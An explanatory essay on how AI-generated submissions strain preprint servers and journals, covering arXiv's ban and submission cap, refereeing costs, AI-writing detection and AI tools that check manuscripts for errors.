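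It makes sense for arXiv to single out review papers when it requires peer review before posting. A review contains no new theorem or data, so a model can assemble one from published work, and a moderator has little to test it against. But the rule shifts the job of checking these papers to journals and conferences, which are short of referees themselves. It also removes most of the reason for posting a review as a preprint, since readers have to wait for peer review anyway.

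### The one-year ban

Dietterich (2026), then chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced the ban in a post on X on 14 May. The ban applies when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check what a language model generated. Dietterich reasoned that in such a case "we can't trust anything in the paper".

Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) lists the examples he gave, including a fabricated reference and a remark from the model to the author. Such a remark might offer to change a 200-word summary, or note that the numbers in a table are illustrative and the author should fill in the real ones.

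According to The Next Web, a moderator who finds such evidence passes it to the section chair, who must confirm it before arXiv imposes the ban. The authors can appeal. arXiv also uses a detection algorithm, but only to flag suspect papers for people to check, and readers can file a complaint about a paper that is already public. Because the penalty requires evidence that anyone can see in the text, it avoids much of the risk of punishing authors for their style.

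The ban lasts a year. After that, Dietterich wrote, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them. Ars Technica (2026) described this requirement as permanent. In July, Sigurðsson gave CERN Courier a milder account, saying that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. Depending on the reason for the suspension, arXiv may then ask for peer-reviewed work, and it typically lifts the restriction after three such submissions. Meeting that condition could still take a mathematician much longer than the ban, because mathematics journals often take many months to referee a paper.

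### Objections to the ban

Some scholars consider a one-year penalty too harsh for a first offence. An author may have checked every lemma and then let a model format the bibliography. A fabricated reference proves only that nobody checked that reference, whereas Dietterich concludes that nothing in the paper deserves trust. But a moderator cannot easily find out which parts the authors checked, so arXiv treats the fabricated reference as a sign of how they handled the rest.

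The high threshold protects authors who make ordinary slips, such as a wrong page number or a misspelled name, which do not prove that a model wrote the entry. Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the ban because she thinks it is aimed mainly at paper mills, businesses that sell ready-made manuscripts. She added that legitimate authors can still appeal.

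Machine Heart, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that the ban extends to coauthors, so it can also affect people who did nothing careless themselves. If Ben had pasted in a fabricated reference along with his lemma, Ana and Chen could have been banned for a year too. Sigurðsson replies that arXiv holds coauthors jointly responsible only if they all agreed to be listed. Adding someone without their knowledge is serious misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to the person's institution.

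arXiv makes another exception for teams of thousands. It would not suspend the whole author list but would trust the collaboration to identify and punish the member who posted the paper without clearance. arXiv would watch that person's later submissions closely and might suspend them as well. Sigurðsson says this has come up several times, including cases in which outsiders named a collaboration as an author without telling it.

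Neither exception helps Ana and Chen, who agreed to sign the paper. The exception for large teams is hard to reconcile with arXiv's principle that each author is fully responsible for everything in a paper. The exception is a sensible compromise, but Sigurðsson did not say how large a team must be to qualify.

Reese Richardson, who researches scientific integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban at scale. He told Times Higher Education that, by one estimate, authors will post thousands of manuscripts with fabricated references on arXiv every year. Someone has to judge each case and answer the appeals. If arXiv found 3,000 such papers a year and each took two person-hours, the work would take 6,000 hours, or three to four full-time jobs. A funded organisation could afford this, but it is a lot to ask of volunteers. The Next Web suggests that arXiv may find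 it easier to raise the money as an independent nonprofit, which it is becoming after more than 20 years at Cornell.

Richardson argues that the ban will not deter others if arXiv punishes only a few offenders to save effort. Sigurðsson concedes that although many tools are possible, testing them and building them into a working system takes a lot of labour, and they soon go out of date as AI systems improve and users adapt. He did not say how many authors arXiv had suspended by July, so outsiders cannot tell whether a careless author runs a real risk of suspension.

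### Two submissions a month

arXiv's cap on submissions took effect on 1 October 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog, Boboris (2026) explains that there used to be a practical limit to how many papers one person could produce, and that moderators restrained the few who went far beyond it. AI has made that limit unclear. She calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

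| Month | New submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| March 2026 | more than 30,000 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 (first month of the cap) | 42,152 |

Monthly submissions to arXiv doubled in the eight years after 2016, growing by about 10% a year, then almost doubled again in the next two, growing by about 40% a year. According to arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* (2026), the server received 2,980,812 papers between August 1991 and 12 March 2026. At September's rate, it would receive that many again in just over six years. That month's papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five submissions.

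闻乐 reports that submissions to cs.AI, the artificial intelligence category, increased more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while those to other categories roughly doubled. Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope", dense AI-written papers and "salami" papers, which split one study into several articles. Dietterich, who by then chaired arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a relatively small proportion of authors took up far more than their share of moderators' time, and that other people's papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

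Under the new rule, each person may make two submissions per calendar month across all categories. Rejected papers count toward the limit because a moderator has already spent time on them, but papers that the submitter deletes before announcement do not. arXiv makes no exception for conference deadlines and advises authors to plan ahead.

Since 2024, authors have been limited to three active submissions at a time, which can be more restrictive when moderation is slow. If an author submits two papers in late October and moderators are still holding both in early November, the author can submit one more but cannot use November's second slot until one of the three clears.

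arXiv's moderation policy applies the cap only to new submissions. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) wondered whether it also covered new versions of papers already on the server, but these have a separate limit of one a week, which starts after the fifth version. Authors who find an error can therefore correct it without using up a new submission, and almost none will need more than one correction a week.

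### How five authors stay within the cap

Each paper counts only toward the cap of the person who submits it, not toward those of its other authors. For example, Dana, Eli, Farah, Goran and Hana might finish seven joint papers in early October. If Dana submits them all, she can send two in each of October, November and December, and the last in January. If Dana, Eli and Farah submit two each and Goran submits one, all seven can go in during October, provided moderators clear papers quickly. The team would still have three submissions left that month, one for Goran and two for Hana.

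All of these papers have the same five authors, so the team can submit ten a month, while an author working alone can submit only two. telescoper expects large collaborations to get round the rule by having different members submit, and arXiv tells coauthors to agree on who will submit.

A paper mill can also rotate submitters, which makes the endorsement rule more important. If an institutional email address were still enough to join, a mill could open an account with each address it had. Now each new submitter has to persuade an established author to vouch for them, or the mill has to recruit people who already have access.

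The cap did not stop submissions from growing. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record total for October, about 4% above September's. Both months had 22 weekdays, so the number of working days does not explain the rise, but October is usually busy. In 2024, with no monthly cap, submissions rose roughly 17%, from 20,569 in September to about 24,000 in October. The smaller rise in 2026 could mean that the cap held some papers back, although a single month is weak evidence.

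Even if it works perfectly, a cap of two submissions per person per month can block only the third and later ones. If AI has mainly enabled many people to write one more paper each, total submissions will keep rising even if everyone obeys the rule.

### SocArXiv, bioRxiv and medRxiv

SocArXiv, a much smaller server for the social sciences, was less able to handle a surge in submissions. It cannot sort papers by subject and send them to the right experts, so all its moderators look at everything. It now accepts only social science and requires submitting authors to link an ORCID account, a free online identifier researchers use to track their publications.

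Anyone can register for an ORCID identifier, so having one makes a person easier to look up but doesn't prove that they are a researcher. arXiv's endorsement rule is stricter because another person has to vouch for the newcomer, but it also shuts out more honest outsiders.

SocArXiv then paused new submissions about AI for 90 days. The pause covered papers that tested or proposed AI models, and theories about the future of AI. It exempted papers already accepted by a peer-reviewed journal and empirical social research on AI in society. Moderators could apply the rule quickly because papers about AI are easier to recognise from their titles than papers written by AI. But the pause turned away careful papers about AI models and would not have stopped a machine-written paper on housing policy. arXiv's restriction on computer science reviews has a similar weakness because it selects papers by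 type and field.

SocArXiv's restrictions did not reduce the pressure much. In February 2026 it was still receiving new papers at a record pace and rejecting a much higher share than before. Its moderators also have to approve every revised version, so authors who correct their work wait in the same queue as everyone else. In the 30 days to 16 February, authors uploaded 454 different papers, and SocArXiv accepted new versions of 99.

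bioRxiv and its medical counterpart, medRxiv, screen submissions for plagiarism, non-scientific material and risks to public health. medRxiv also asks authors to declare their funding, competing interests and ethics approval. It does not accept narrative reviews or opinion pieces, so it already had a broader version of the restriction that arXiv applied to computer science in 2025. bioRxiv has refused a whole class of papers before. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, it stopped accepting manuscripts that predicted treatments from computer modelling alone. Such papers were quick to produce and hard to screen, and a false one could have harmed patients.

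### Does volunteers' time now set the pace of science?

The biologist Avasthi (2026) argues that the amount of science entering the record each month "is now set by human bandwidth". She says that Claude organised her essay from her complaints and that she then revised it. AI removed the old practical limit on writing papers, and in her view arXiv has replaced it with a limit set by what its volunteers can manage. Scientists who work fastest with AI reach this limit first, and she thinks they are often the people open science most needs.

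She also argues that if a small share of authors causes the strain, arXiv should restrict those authors. Instead, the cap restricts a laboratory with three papers to post after two years' work, or a student posting the chapters of a thesis, while a paper mill can avoid it by changing submitters. Because rejected papers count towards the cap, one volunteer's doubtful judgment can use up half an author's monthly allowance. She expects that authors will withhold unusual or unfinished work for fear of wasting a slot, although preprints are meant for sharing work early.

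Her main charge is too strong. arXiv has not capped total submissions, and it received more papers in the first month of the per-person cap than in any earlier month. Volunteers' time also affected the pace before October, because papers waited in a queue for a moderator. A careful author's only paper of the year could wait behind someone else's tenth of the month. The cap shifts some of that waiting to the person with ten papers, which seems fairer even though some of the ten may be good.

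Avasthi's argument about who bears the burden is stronger. arXiv used to let moderators decide whose submissions to limit, but each decision took time, which moderators are short of. A program can apply a uniform cap with almost no effort from them. arXiv could keep most of that advantage and still treat good authors better, for instance by automatically giving a third slot to anyone whose last ten submissions all passed moderation. Some prolific authors of poor papers would also qualify, so arXiv would have to check how well past acceptance predicts quality.

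She proposes having machines do more of the screening. Real research produces raw data, code and successive versions, so she would let papers that link to these records through quickly and hold the others for a closer look. She thinks honest researchers could attach the records easily, while a paper mill would struggle to fake them for thousands of papers.

This would work better for experiments than for proofs. A mathematician who works with pen and paper has no data to deposit, and a model can generate plausible earlier drafts as easily as the final one. A machine-checked proof would be much better evidence, but most mathematical papers do not have one. arXiv would also face the problem Sigurðsson described, that screening tools take a lot of work to introduce and soon go out of date.

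Avasthi notes that arXiv has promised to monitor and adjust the cap but has not said under what conditions it would lift it. While the cap remains, it will most restrict people who work alone. A mathematician who uses a model to finish three sound papers in October, for example, has no coauthor to submit the third and has to hold it until November.

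## The growing cost of refereeing

Unlike a preprint server, a journal has to find experts to read the proofs it receives. Greiffenhagen reported that this reading takes eight to ten hours per paper. AI has increased the number of papers much more than the number of people who can judge them.

### Why editors cannot simply find more referees

Editors usually find referees by asking someone they know or searching for people who have published on the subject. *Where will all the papers go?* (Craven, 2026) explains why neither method will bring in enough new referees. Craven, a mathematician at the University of Birmingham, expects editors to avoid people who produce papers mainly with AI, because producing such papers doesn't show that someone can judge a proof. An editor who searches an unfamiliar field may pick one by accident. Otherwise requests go to the same established experts, who take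 on too many or refuse more often.

In *Who should still peer-review, for whom, and with what tools?*, Haubrock (2026) writes that many researchers already decline invitations to review or don't answer them. He partly blames large commercial publishers, which rely on referees' unpaid labour.

Refereeing has also depended on a rough exchange of favours. Craven reviews other people's papers because he wants somebody to review his, and he does slightly more than his share because editors seldom ask early-career mathematicians. AI increases the number of papers without adding referees whom journals accept. Craven estimates that he could now produce two minor but useful papers in a day and read them carefully enough that any remaining errors would be subtle. That would be 440 papers in a year of 220 working days. If journals sent each paper to two referees, and each referee spent ten hours on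 it, refereeing that one author's work would take 8,800 hours, or about five full-time jobs.

### What happens when submissions double

All the numbers in the following example are illustrative. A journal receives 600 submissions a year. Its editors turn down half without consulting a referee, which is called desk rejection, and send each of the other 300 to two referees, who spend ten hours each. The work needed is

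$$N \times s \times r \times h = 600 \times 0.5 \times 2 \times 10 = 6{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

where *N* is submissions per year, *s* the share sent to referees, *r* the number of referees per paper and *h* the hours per report. Suppose the referees can give exactly 6,000 hours a year (*H*), so there is no queue. If submissions then jump and *H* stays the same, a paper that arrives *t* years after the jump has to wait

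$$\left(\frac{N s r h}{H} - 1\right) t \text{ years}$$

before a referee can start on it.

| Submissions per year | Hours per report | Hours needed | Wait for a paper sent one year after the jump | Desk rejection rate that prevents a queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10 | 6,000 | None | 50% |
| 900 | 10 | 9,000 | 6 months | 67% |
| 1,200 | 10 | 12,000 | 1 year | 75% |
| 1,200 | 15 | 18,000 | 2 years | 83% |

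When submissions double, the wait for review grows by a year every year unless the editors desk-reject 900 papers a year instead of 300. If the extra submissions are bad, the journal loses little except the editors' time. If they are as good as the old ones, the editors reject 300 papers a year that they would once have sent to referees.

### Mathematics journals that closed their doors

Craven counted 4,040 mathematics papers submitted to arXiv in January 2026 and 6,307 in August, a rise of 56%. A report by the Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, summarised by Torres (2026) in *No. 033*, put September's submissions 75% above those of a year earlier. Many of these papers reach journals a few weeks after they appear as preprints.

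Before this surge, the small journal *Notes on Number Theory and Discrete Mathematics* closed to new papers for two months from 1 December 2025 because its volunteers could not keep up. Its notice did not mention AI (NNTDM, 2025), and Craven dates the usefulness of commercial language models in mathematics only to about June 2026.

In October 2026, six probability and statistics journals paused new submissions together. In *ESAIM*, an announcement from the publisher EDP Sciences, Sargsyan attributes the rise in submissions largely to AI. The publisher's journal *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics* closed to new submissions from 19 October to 8 November but still accepted revisions of papers already under review. Not all six journals were necessarily overwhelmed, since *Bernoulli* joined in solidarity with the editors of three others, according to the Bernoulli Society (2026).

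These notices show that editors felt overloaded, but not by how much, because they give no submission counts or waiting times. A three-week pause does little to reduce the load. At the example journal, with 1,200 submissions a year, it would hold back about 70 papers, and most of their authors would presumably submit them when the journal reopened. The pause was more useful for writing rules. *Bernoulli* used it to revise its aims and scope and adopt an AI policy for authors, reviewers and editors.

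### What one journal measured

The management journal *Organization Science* has published much better data. Four members of its AI task force analysed 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions were 42% higher in the two years ending in November 2025 than in the previous two years. The earlier period includes the first year of ChatGPT, so this is only roughly a before-and-after comparison.

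They identified AI writing with the detector Pangram, which gives each text a score from zero to one. They scored the abstracts, then checked about 230 full manuscripts and found that the abstract was a good guide to the full text on average but not for every paper. Submissions from before ChatGPT served as a baseline, and Pangram classified nearly all of them as human. The method cannot detect whether authors used AI for analysis or ideas.

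| AI score of the abstract | Submissions since ChatGPT | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Editors probably did not know which papers AI had written, so the table suggests they judged the heavily AI-written ones to be worse. But when the task force compared papers by the same authors, the link between AI use and rejection was no longer statistically significant. Perhaps authors with weaker papers use more AI, and the AI itself makes less difference than the table suggests.

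At *Organization Science*, the most heavily AI-written papers made up 10% of submissions but only 6% of the papers sent to referees, so most of the extra work fell on editors. The journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60, and some deputy editors handled more than 250 manuscripts a year. In the example above, a journal with 42% more submissions and a fixed supply of referees would have to raise its desk rejection rate from 50% to 65%. *Organization Science* desk-rejected about 48% of submissions after ChatGPT's release. It kept the load on each person stable mainly by recruiting more people, which a journal in a small branch of mathematics may be unable to do.

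### Machine learning conferences

The largest conferences in machine learning were growing fast before AI could write a paper, so not all of their growth comes from AI. Gartenberg and colleagues report that NeurIPS received 75% more submissions in 2025 than in 2023. *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) reports that ICLR, another leading conference, had about 20,000 submissions in 2026 and has grown by as much as 60% in a year. It also quotes a post by the AI researcher Denny Zhou, who wrote in September that ICLR 2027 had received more submissions than all previous years combined.

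Goldsmith-Pinkham, an economist, finds slower growth in his own field, even though a quarter to a half of its working papers contain AI writing. He suggests that economists have fewer new questions to study, and that having to present and defend their work discourages them from submitting papers they barely understand.

The chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track checked submissions for AI-written text (NeurIPS, 2026). The track's rules allowed AI only for copy editing and similar small changes. The chairs used Pangram, which split each paper into passages of about 250 to 350 words and flagged those that AI had probably written. It flagged every passage in 273 of the 969 submissions (28%), compared with 8% of submissions in 2025 and none of the 159 papers from a similar conference held before ChatGPT.

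A long passage can trigger a flag even if AI wrote only part of it, so the chairs repeated the test with passages of about 100 words. The share of papers with at least 90% of their text flagged fell from 43% to 13%. They also tried twelve ways of using AI on text from ten older papers, and Pangram flagged none of the text produced in permitted ways. Ten papers is a small sample to base rejections on, although the chairs also considered what authors had declared and how many papers they had submitted. They desk-rejected 178 papers, 18% of the total, and asked for evidence that humans had done the substantial work on another 123.

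### Why polished errors take longer to find

A referee can often reject a clumsy proof quickly, because one fatal mistake is enough. A language model writes in the same confident tone throughout, so its proofs lack the careless passages that usually make referees suspicious.

Gartenberg and colleagues found that AI-written abstracts used fewer hedging words, such as "might", and included more specific details, but were harder to read. Hedges can help referees, because a mathematician who writes that a bound "should follow" from an earlier lemma unintentionally shows them which step to check.

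Suppose a 40-page proof fails in a routine-looking lemma on page 31. If the author has also muddled the definitions on page 2, the referee may give up within an hour. If everything else is sound and well written, the referee first checks the step where the difficulty ought to be and finds nothing wrong. Only a line-by-line reading will then expose the error, so a wrong paper takes about as long to referee as a correct one. If reports took 15 hours instead of ten, a journal's editors would have to reject 83% of papers at the desk (last row of the first table).

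The NeurIPS chairs make a similar complaint about arguments in prose. They write that AI text is "often slick" but can depart from what its authors meant, and that submitting it "externalises the cost of verifying that work". Some authors do check every line, but a referee cannot tell which ones.

Neither group measured how long referees spent on AI-written papers, so the evidence is indirect. The desk rejections at *Organization Science* suggest that editors can spot weak AI-written papers quickly, at least in management research. This is harder for mathematics editors, because a false lemma can look exactly like a true one.

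### AI-written papers that passed review

In March 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI reported that a workshop at ICLR had accepted a paper by its AI Scientist, a system that proposes an idea, runs the experiments and writes up the results. Sakana's staff had picked three of the system's papers and submitted them with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI, but not which ones. The accepted paper, which reported a negative result about training neural networks, received an average score of 6.33 out of 10. Sakana withdrew it before publication, as agreed. The company's staff found citation errors and judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference, which accepts a much smaller share of papers than workshops do.

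AI-written papers have since passed review without such an arrangement. Gartenberg and colleagues write that the flood of submissions to NeurIPS led it to accept AI-generated research, though they do not say how much. According to the NeurIPS chairs, Pangram classified about 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated.

*Organization Science* has published almost nothing with detectable AI writing, but its task force also checked whether rejected papers later appeared in other journals. It found that 1.9% of the most heavily AI-written ones did, compared with 0.8% of those with little or no AI writing. The first figure represents only about eight papers, none of them in a selective journal. Still, a rejected paper can go to another journal and take up more referees' time.

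### Charging authors for the cost of checking

Journals could limit how many papers each author may submit, as arXiv does with its cap of two a month. A quota is easy to run, and it would stop anyone from submitting papers at Craven's rate of two a day. But if only one journal adopts a quota, authors can send their next paper to another journal. Prolific authors, whom a quota would restrict most, told Times Higher Education that their output could be explained.

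A fee or deposit would make authors pay for some of the work they create for editors and referees. Many economics and finance journals already charge for submissions. Suppose a journal took a deposit of €200 and kept it only if the editors desk-rejected the paper. An author with one sound paper would probably get the money back, while someone who sent in 440 poor ones would lose €88,000. The deposit would still be a serious obstacle for a doctoral student without a grant, but not for an AI lab. Keeping deposits would also give journals a financial reason to reject papers, so the money should go to someone other than the publisher.

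Requiring authors to review in return for submitting is the only one of these remedies that makes the supply of refereeing grow with demand. The example journal sends half its submissions to two referees each, so it needs an average of one report per submission. If every submission came with a promise of one competent report, the journal could handle any number of papers. Large machine learning conferences already require many authors to review.

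The weakness of this plan is that it requires competent referees. Craven expects editors to avoid using the people who submit the most AI-written papers as referees, and some of those people would also have a language model write their reviews. Haubrock says that some reviewers already rely heavily on AI to save time, and more than 30% of recent reviews at *Organization Science* show some AI writing. Haubrock would prefer to treat human review as scarce and save it for questions that require scientific judgment.

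### Asking for evidence, and rejecting faster

Journals could also ask authors to show that they have checked a paper before anyone else has to. The NeurIPS chairs required the 123 groups of authors they contacted to supply a version history, with one draft from before they used AI and another from just after its largest edits. The groups also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that humans had verified the result. The chairs expect such records to become standard. The records help to establish who had the ideas, but not whether a proof is correct, since mathematicians can write false proofs without AI.

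For mathematics, an AI check of the proof would be more relevant. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), by Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich, recommends one before posting any manuscript. He and his colleagues used an AI model to search for counterexamples to the main theorems of arXiv papers. The search flagged major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but in 1.5% of 137 papers from the following two months. Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably run their own checks and fixed what they found. He also warns that an AI model may be worse at finding errors in an AI-written argument. The lower figure represents two papers, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

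A required check would take authors little time or money and would catch some errors before a referee spent time on them. But if authors and journals use similar AI models, the models will probably miss the same errors, and a report that finds no errors may make the referee less careful.

Faster desk rejection needs no new system, spares referees work, and lets authors try another journal within days. The risk is that editors judge papers hastily on superficial grounds. At *Organization Science*, teams whose members all worked in countries where English is not the native language were about 32 percentage points more likely to be desk-rejected, even after the task force accounted for readability and AI use. AI-assisted writing did not narrow the gap. The gap may reflect topics or methods as well as prejudice, but a journal that rejects more papers on a quick reading should check whose papers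 it is rejecting.

Trombetti's *ProofForum* (2026) proposes moving some of the work out of journals. He is building a public site where mathematicians can discuss, correct, attribute and eventually validate AI-generated results. Craven also asks why such results should go to journals at all, since an AI lab gains more from a press release than from a publication. A separate site would shorten the journals' queues, but the people validating its proofs would often be the same mathematicians editors now ask to referee.

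### When every paper is correct

Most of these remedies assume that the extra papers are bad. In *A new type of paper mill*, Dolores-Cuenca (2026), a postdoctoral researcher at Yonsei University in Seoul, warns of a business that would sell good ones. He imagines a company that trains one AI system to find questions mathematicians care about and gives thousands of these questions to other systems to solve. Even if the systems solved only a small percentage, the company would have publishable papers. It could formalise the proofs to filter out mistakes, then sell the authorship. Some experts he spoke to thought this plausible within a few years and could not say how journals would detect it.

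He worries mainly about false credit, which would distort hiring, promotion and grants. But such a business would also strain referees, especially if it sold minor but useful results like those Craven can now produce in a day. If it sent the example journal 600 correct papers a year, submissions would double and the queue would grow exactly as before. An AI check would find no errors, and a machine-checked proof would only make the papers look more trustworthy. Deposits would add to the price, but buyers would get the money back whenever a paper went to review. Detection software would not help either, because a buyer can rewrite the text.

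Editors could still reject more papers as unimportant. The mathematician Frank Calegari, whose argument Torres summarises, wants journals to demand much more of a paper's writing, ideas and exposition. That would reduce referees' load, but honest mathematicians who prove minor theorems would have fewer places to publish them.

Another option is to question the authors. Goldsmith-Pinkham mentions an account of interviews with ten groups of authors whose papers ICLR had desk-rejected. Only one group answered all the questions, while the others struggled or never completed an interview. These papers were already under suspicion, so we can infer little from the result about authors in general. A half-hour interview would take much less time than ten hours of refereeing, and it would expose a buyer who had never read the paper, though one who had studied it for a week might well pass. Dolores-Cuenca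 also points out that honest speakers may give poor talks because they are nervous, inexperienced or working in a second language.

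## Using AI to find errors in papers

A language model can read a long paper and list suspected errors within minutes. Authors use these lists before they submit a manuscript, referees and conferences use them during review, and other researchers use them once the paper is public. The lists contain false alarms, so someone who understands the paper has to check each item.

### Checks by authors before submission

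An author uploads a draft to an AI system, receives comments and decides which ones to act on. Nobody else has to see the comments, and the author is responsible for the paper either way.

On 14 October 2026, Google opened Deep Review, a public AI tool that helps researchers find errors in their manuscripts. A review takes about 10 to 20 minutes and attaches each comment to the passage it concerns (Buntz, 2026, *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors*). Google had already given feedback on more than 15,000 manuscripts in pilots at four computer science conferences. The pilots ran separately from formal peer review. Anyone can now get two free reviews a week (Torres, 2026, *No. 030*).

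*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes how Deep Review's predecessor works. One AI agent divides the paper into segments, such as theory and experiments, and assigns more computing time to the harder ones. Other agents each check one segment, with the whole paper available for context. A final agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to catch references to papers or theorems that do not exist.

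The developers divided the work for two reasons. First, a model that receives a long paper in a single request may run out of working memory before it has checked the hard parts. Second, repeating the request would find more errors but would also make them harder to pick out. If a model lists ten suspected problems each time and has a one in ten chance of including the fatal one, the author has to read about 100 to find it.

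Jayaram and colleagues tested the tool on 26 papers in mathematics and computer science with 29 known errors in equations or proofs, all of which had led to published corrections or retractions. The tool found 26 of the 29 errors (89.7%), while the same model found 16 (55.2%) when given a single request. In a paper on Banach spaces, the model accepted a false claim about linear maps when given a single request, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

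With only 29 errors in the test, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 74% to 96% for the tool and 38% to 72% for the single request. They don't overlap, so the tool is probably better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The errors were also public before the test, so some may have been in the model's training data.

The test did not count false alarms, but there were some in the pilots, where authors complained that the tool sometimes marked correct proofs as wrong. Jayaram and colleagues surveyed authors at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, and ICML, a machine learning conference.

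| Authors' answers | STOC (124 authors) | ICML (733 authors) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92% |
| Found the comments mostly or entirely factual | 56% | 65% |
| Learned of a gap in the theory that took over an hour to fix | 12% | 35% |

One author described a bug that "evaded us for months" and required adding or changing seven or eight pages to fix. Deep Review had checked over 4,700 submissions, so fewer than one author in five responded, and those it helped may have been more likely to do so. Byrnes (2026), an outside reviewer, called the tool "impressive, flawed, and historic" in *A review of Google's AI paper checker*.

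False alarms do the least harm at this stage because an author who wrote the proof can usually dismiss a bad objection quickly. An author like Ben, who pasted in a proof without understanding it, cannot do this and might ask a second model to settle the matter, or try to fix a lemma that was already correct.

### Help for referees

A referee or conference gives an AI model a manuscript and gets back either a list of suspected errors or a complete draft report. The referee has to confirm the errors before the editor relies on them. Because manuscripts are confidential, referees may use only certain tools. Springer Nature and Google DeepMind announced in October 2026 that they were building an assistant for referees that runs only in the publisher's closed system. *AI同行评审即将登场* (冯, 2026) reports that the prototype points out passages that may need attention and the referee judges them.

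Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured how many errors such systems catch. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors involved mathematics, numbers, citations or general matters such as a contradiction between the abstract and the text, and ranged from a reversed sign on a minor term to percentages that added up to more than 100. The team then ran twelve reviewing systems. They gave some models a one-sentence request for a referee report and also tried a 978-line set of instructions.

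| System | Instructions | Astrophysics: all errors | Astrophysics: mathematics | Machine learning: all errors | Machine learning: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 60.5% | 73.8% | 63.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 36.7% | 32.5% | 43.9% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 11.9% | 2.4% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 61.3% | 75.6% | 81.1% | 91.1% |
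| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 53.3% | 55.0% | 72.2% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | 37.3% | 45.2% | 51.1% | 62.2% |
| Skepthical (the team's own system) | Detailed | 70.6% | 73.8% | 76.7% | 77.8% |

The choice of model mattered most. With the same one-sentence request, the best and worst models differed by about 50 percentage points in both fields. An editor who is told that "an AI check found nothing" therefore learns very little without knowing which model was used and what instructions it was given.

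Detailed instructions helped most where the model was weak. They also changed how Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs, checked the astrophysics papers. It read each paper and replied when given a one-sentence instruction, but with the detailed version it wrote 21 scripts to check calculations and caught 91% of the numerical errors. It never opened a cited paper, although it had access to arXiv. Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers, caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, perhaps because the models had already learned that literature in training.

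Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the systems on clean copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of objections were judged clearly false, but objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of the mathematical objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The team used part of Skepthical to judge the objections, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. If a model raises six mathematical objections, four of them false, a referee who spends half an hour on each of the six will spend three hours, about a third of the time a mathematician typically spends on a whole review.

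Using several models catches more errors than using one. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems caught 93. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak created by deleting information from the papers. A model can detect that two numbers disagree, but it has much less evidence to work with if a paper never mentions that some participants were excluded. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would also increase as a journal added models.

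Human referees often miss errors. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, cite an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. AI systems are improving quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, report that one model caught 99% of errors in policy evaluation papers in July 2026, up from about 30% for models eighteen months earlier. The 99% result comes from the part of their benchmark with one error at a time, and they measured false alarms with a different model. The low detection rates in the table above are for models that their makers have since replaced, and may soon be out of date. Even with a high detection rate, a referee would still have to judge which of a model's objections are correct.

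### Searching published mathematics for counterexamples

Anyone can check a public paper for errors. A reader who finds one may be able to prove it, but only the authors or the journal can correct the official version.

In October 2026, MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, published a search of this kind. Its researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of arXiv papers and look for explicit counterexamples, cases where a theorem's conditions hold but its conclusion fails. They then had each counterexample verified and classified by severity, as Gehrunger, one of the researchers, explains on Proofs and Prompts. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of papers.

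| Result | January 2025 to July 2026 | August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 234 (35.67%) | 83 (60.58%) |
| Edge case: the intent is clear but the literal statement fails | 183 (27.9%) | 30 (21.9%) |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 200 (30.49%) | 22 (16.06%) |
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 39 (5.95%) | 2 (1.46%) |
| All papers | 656 | 137 |

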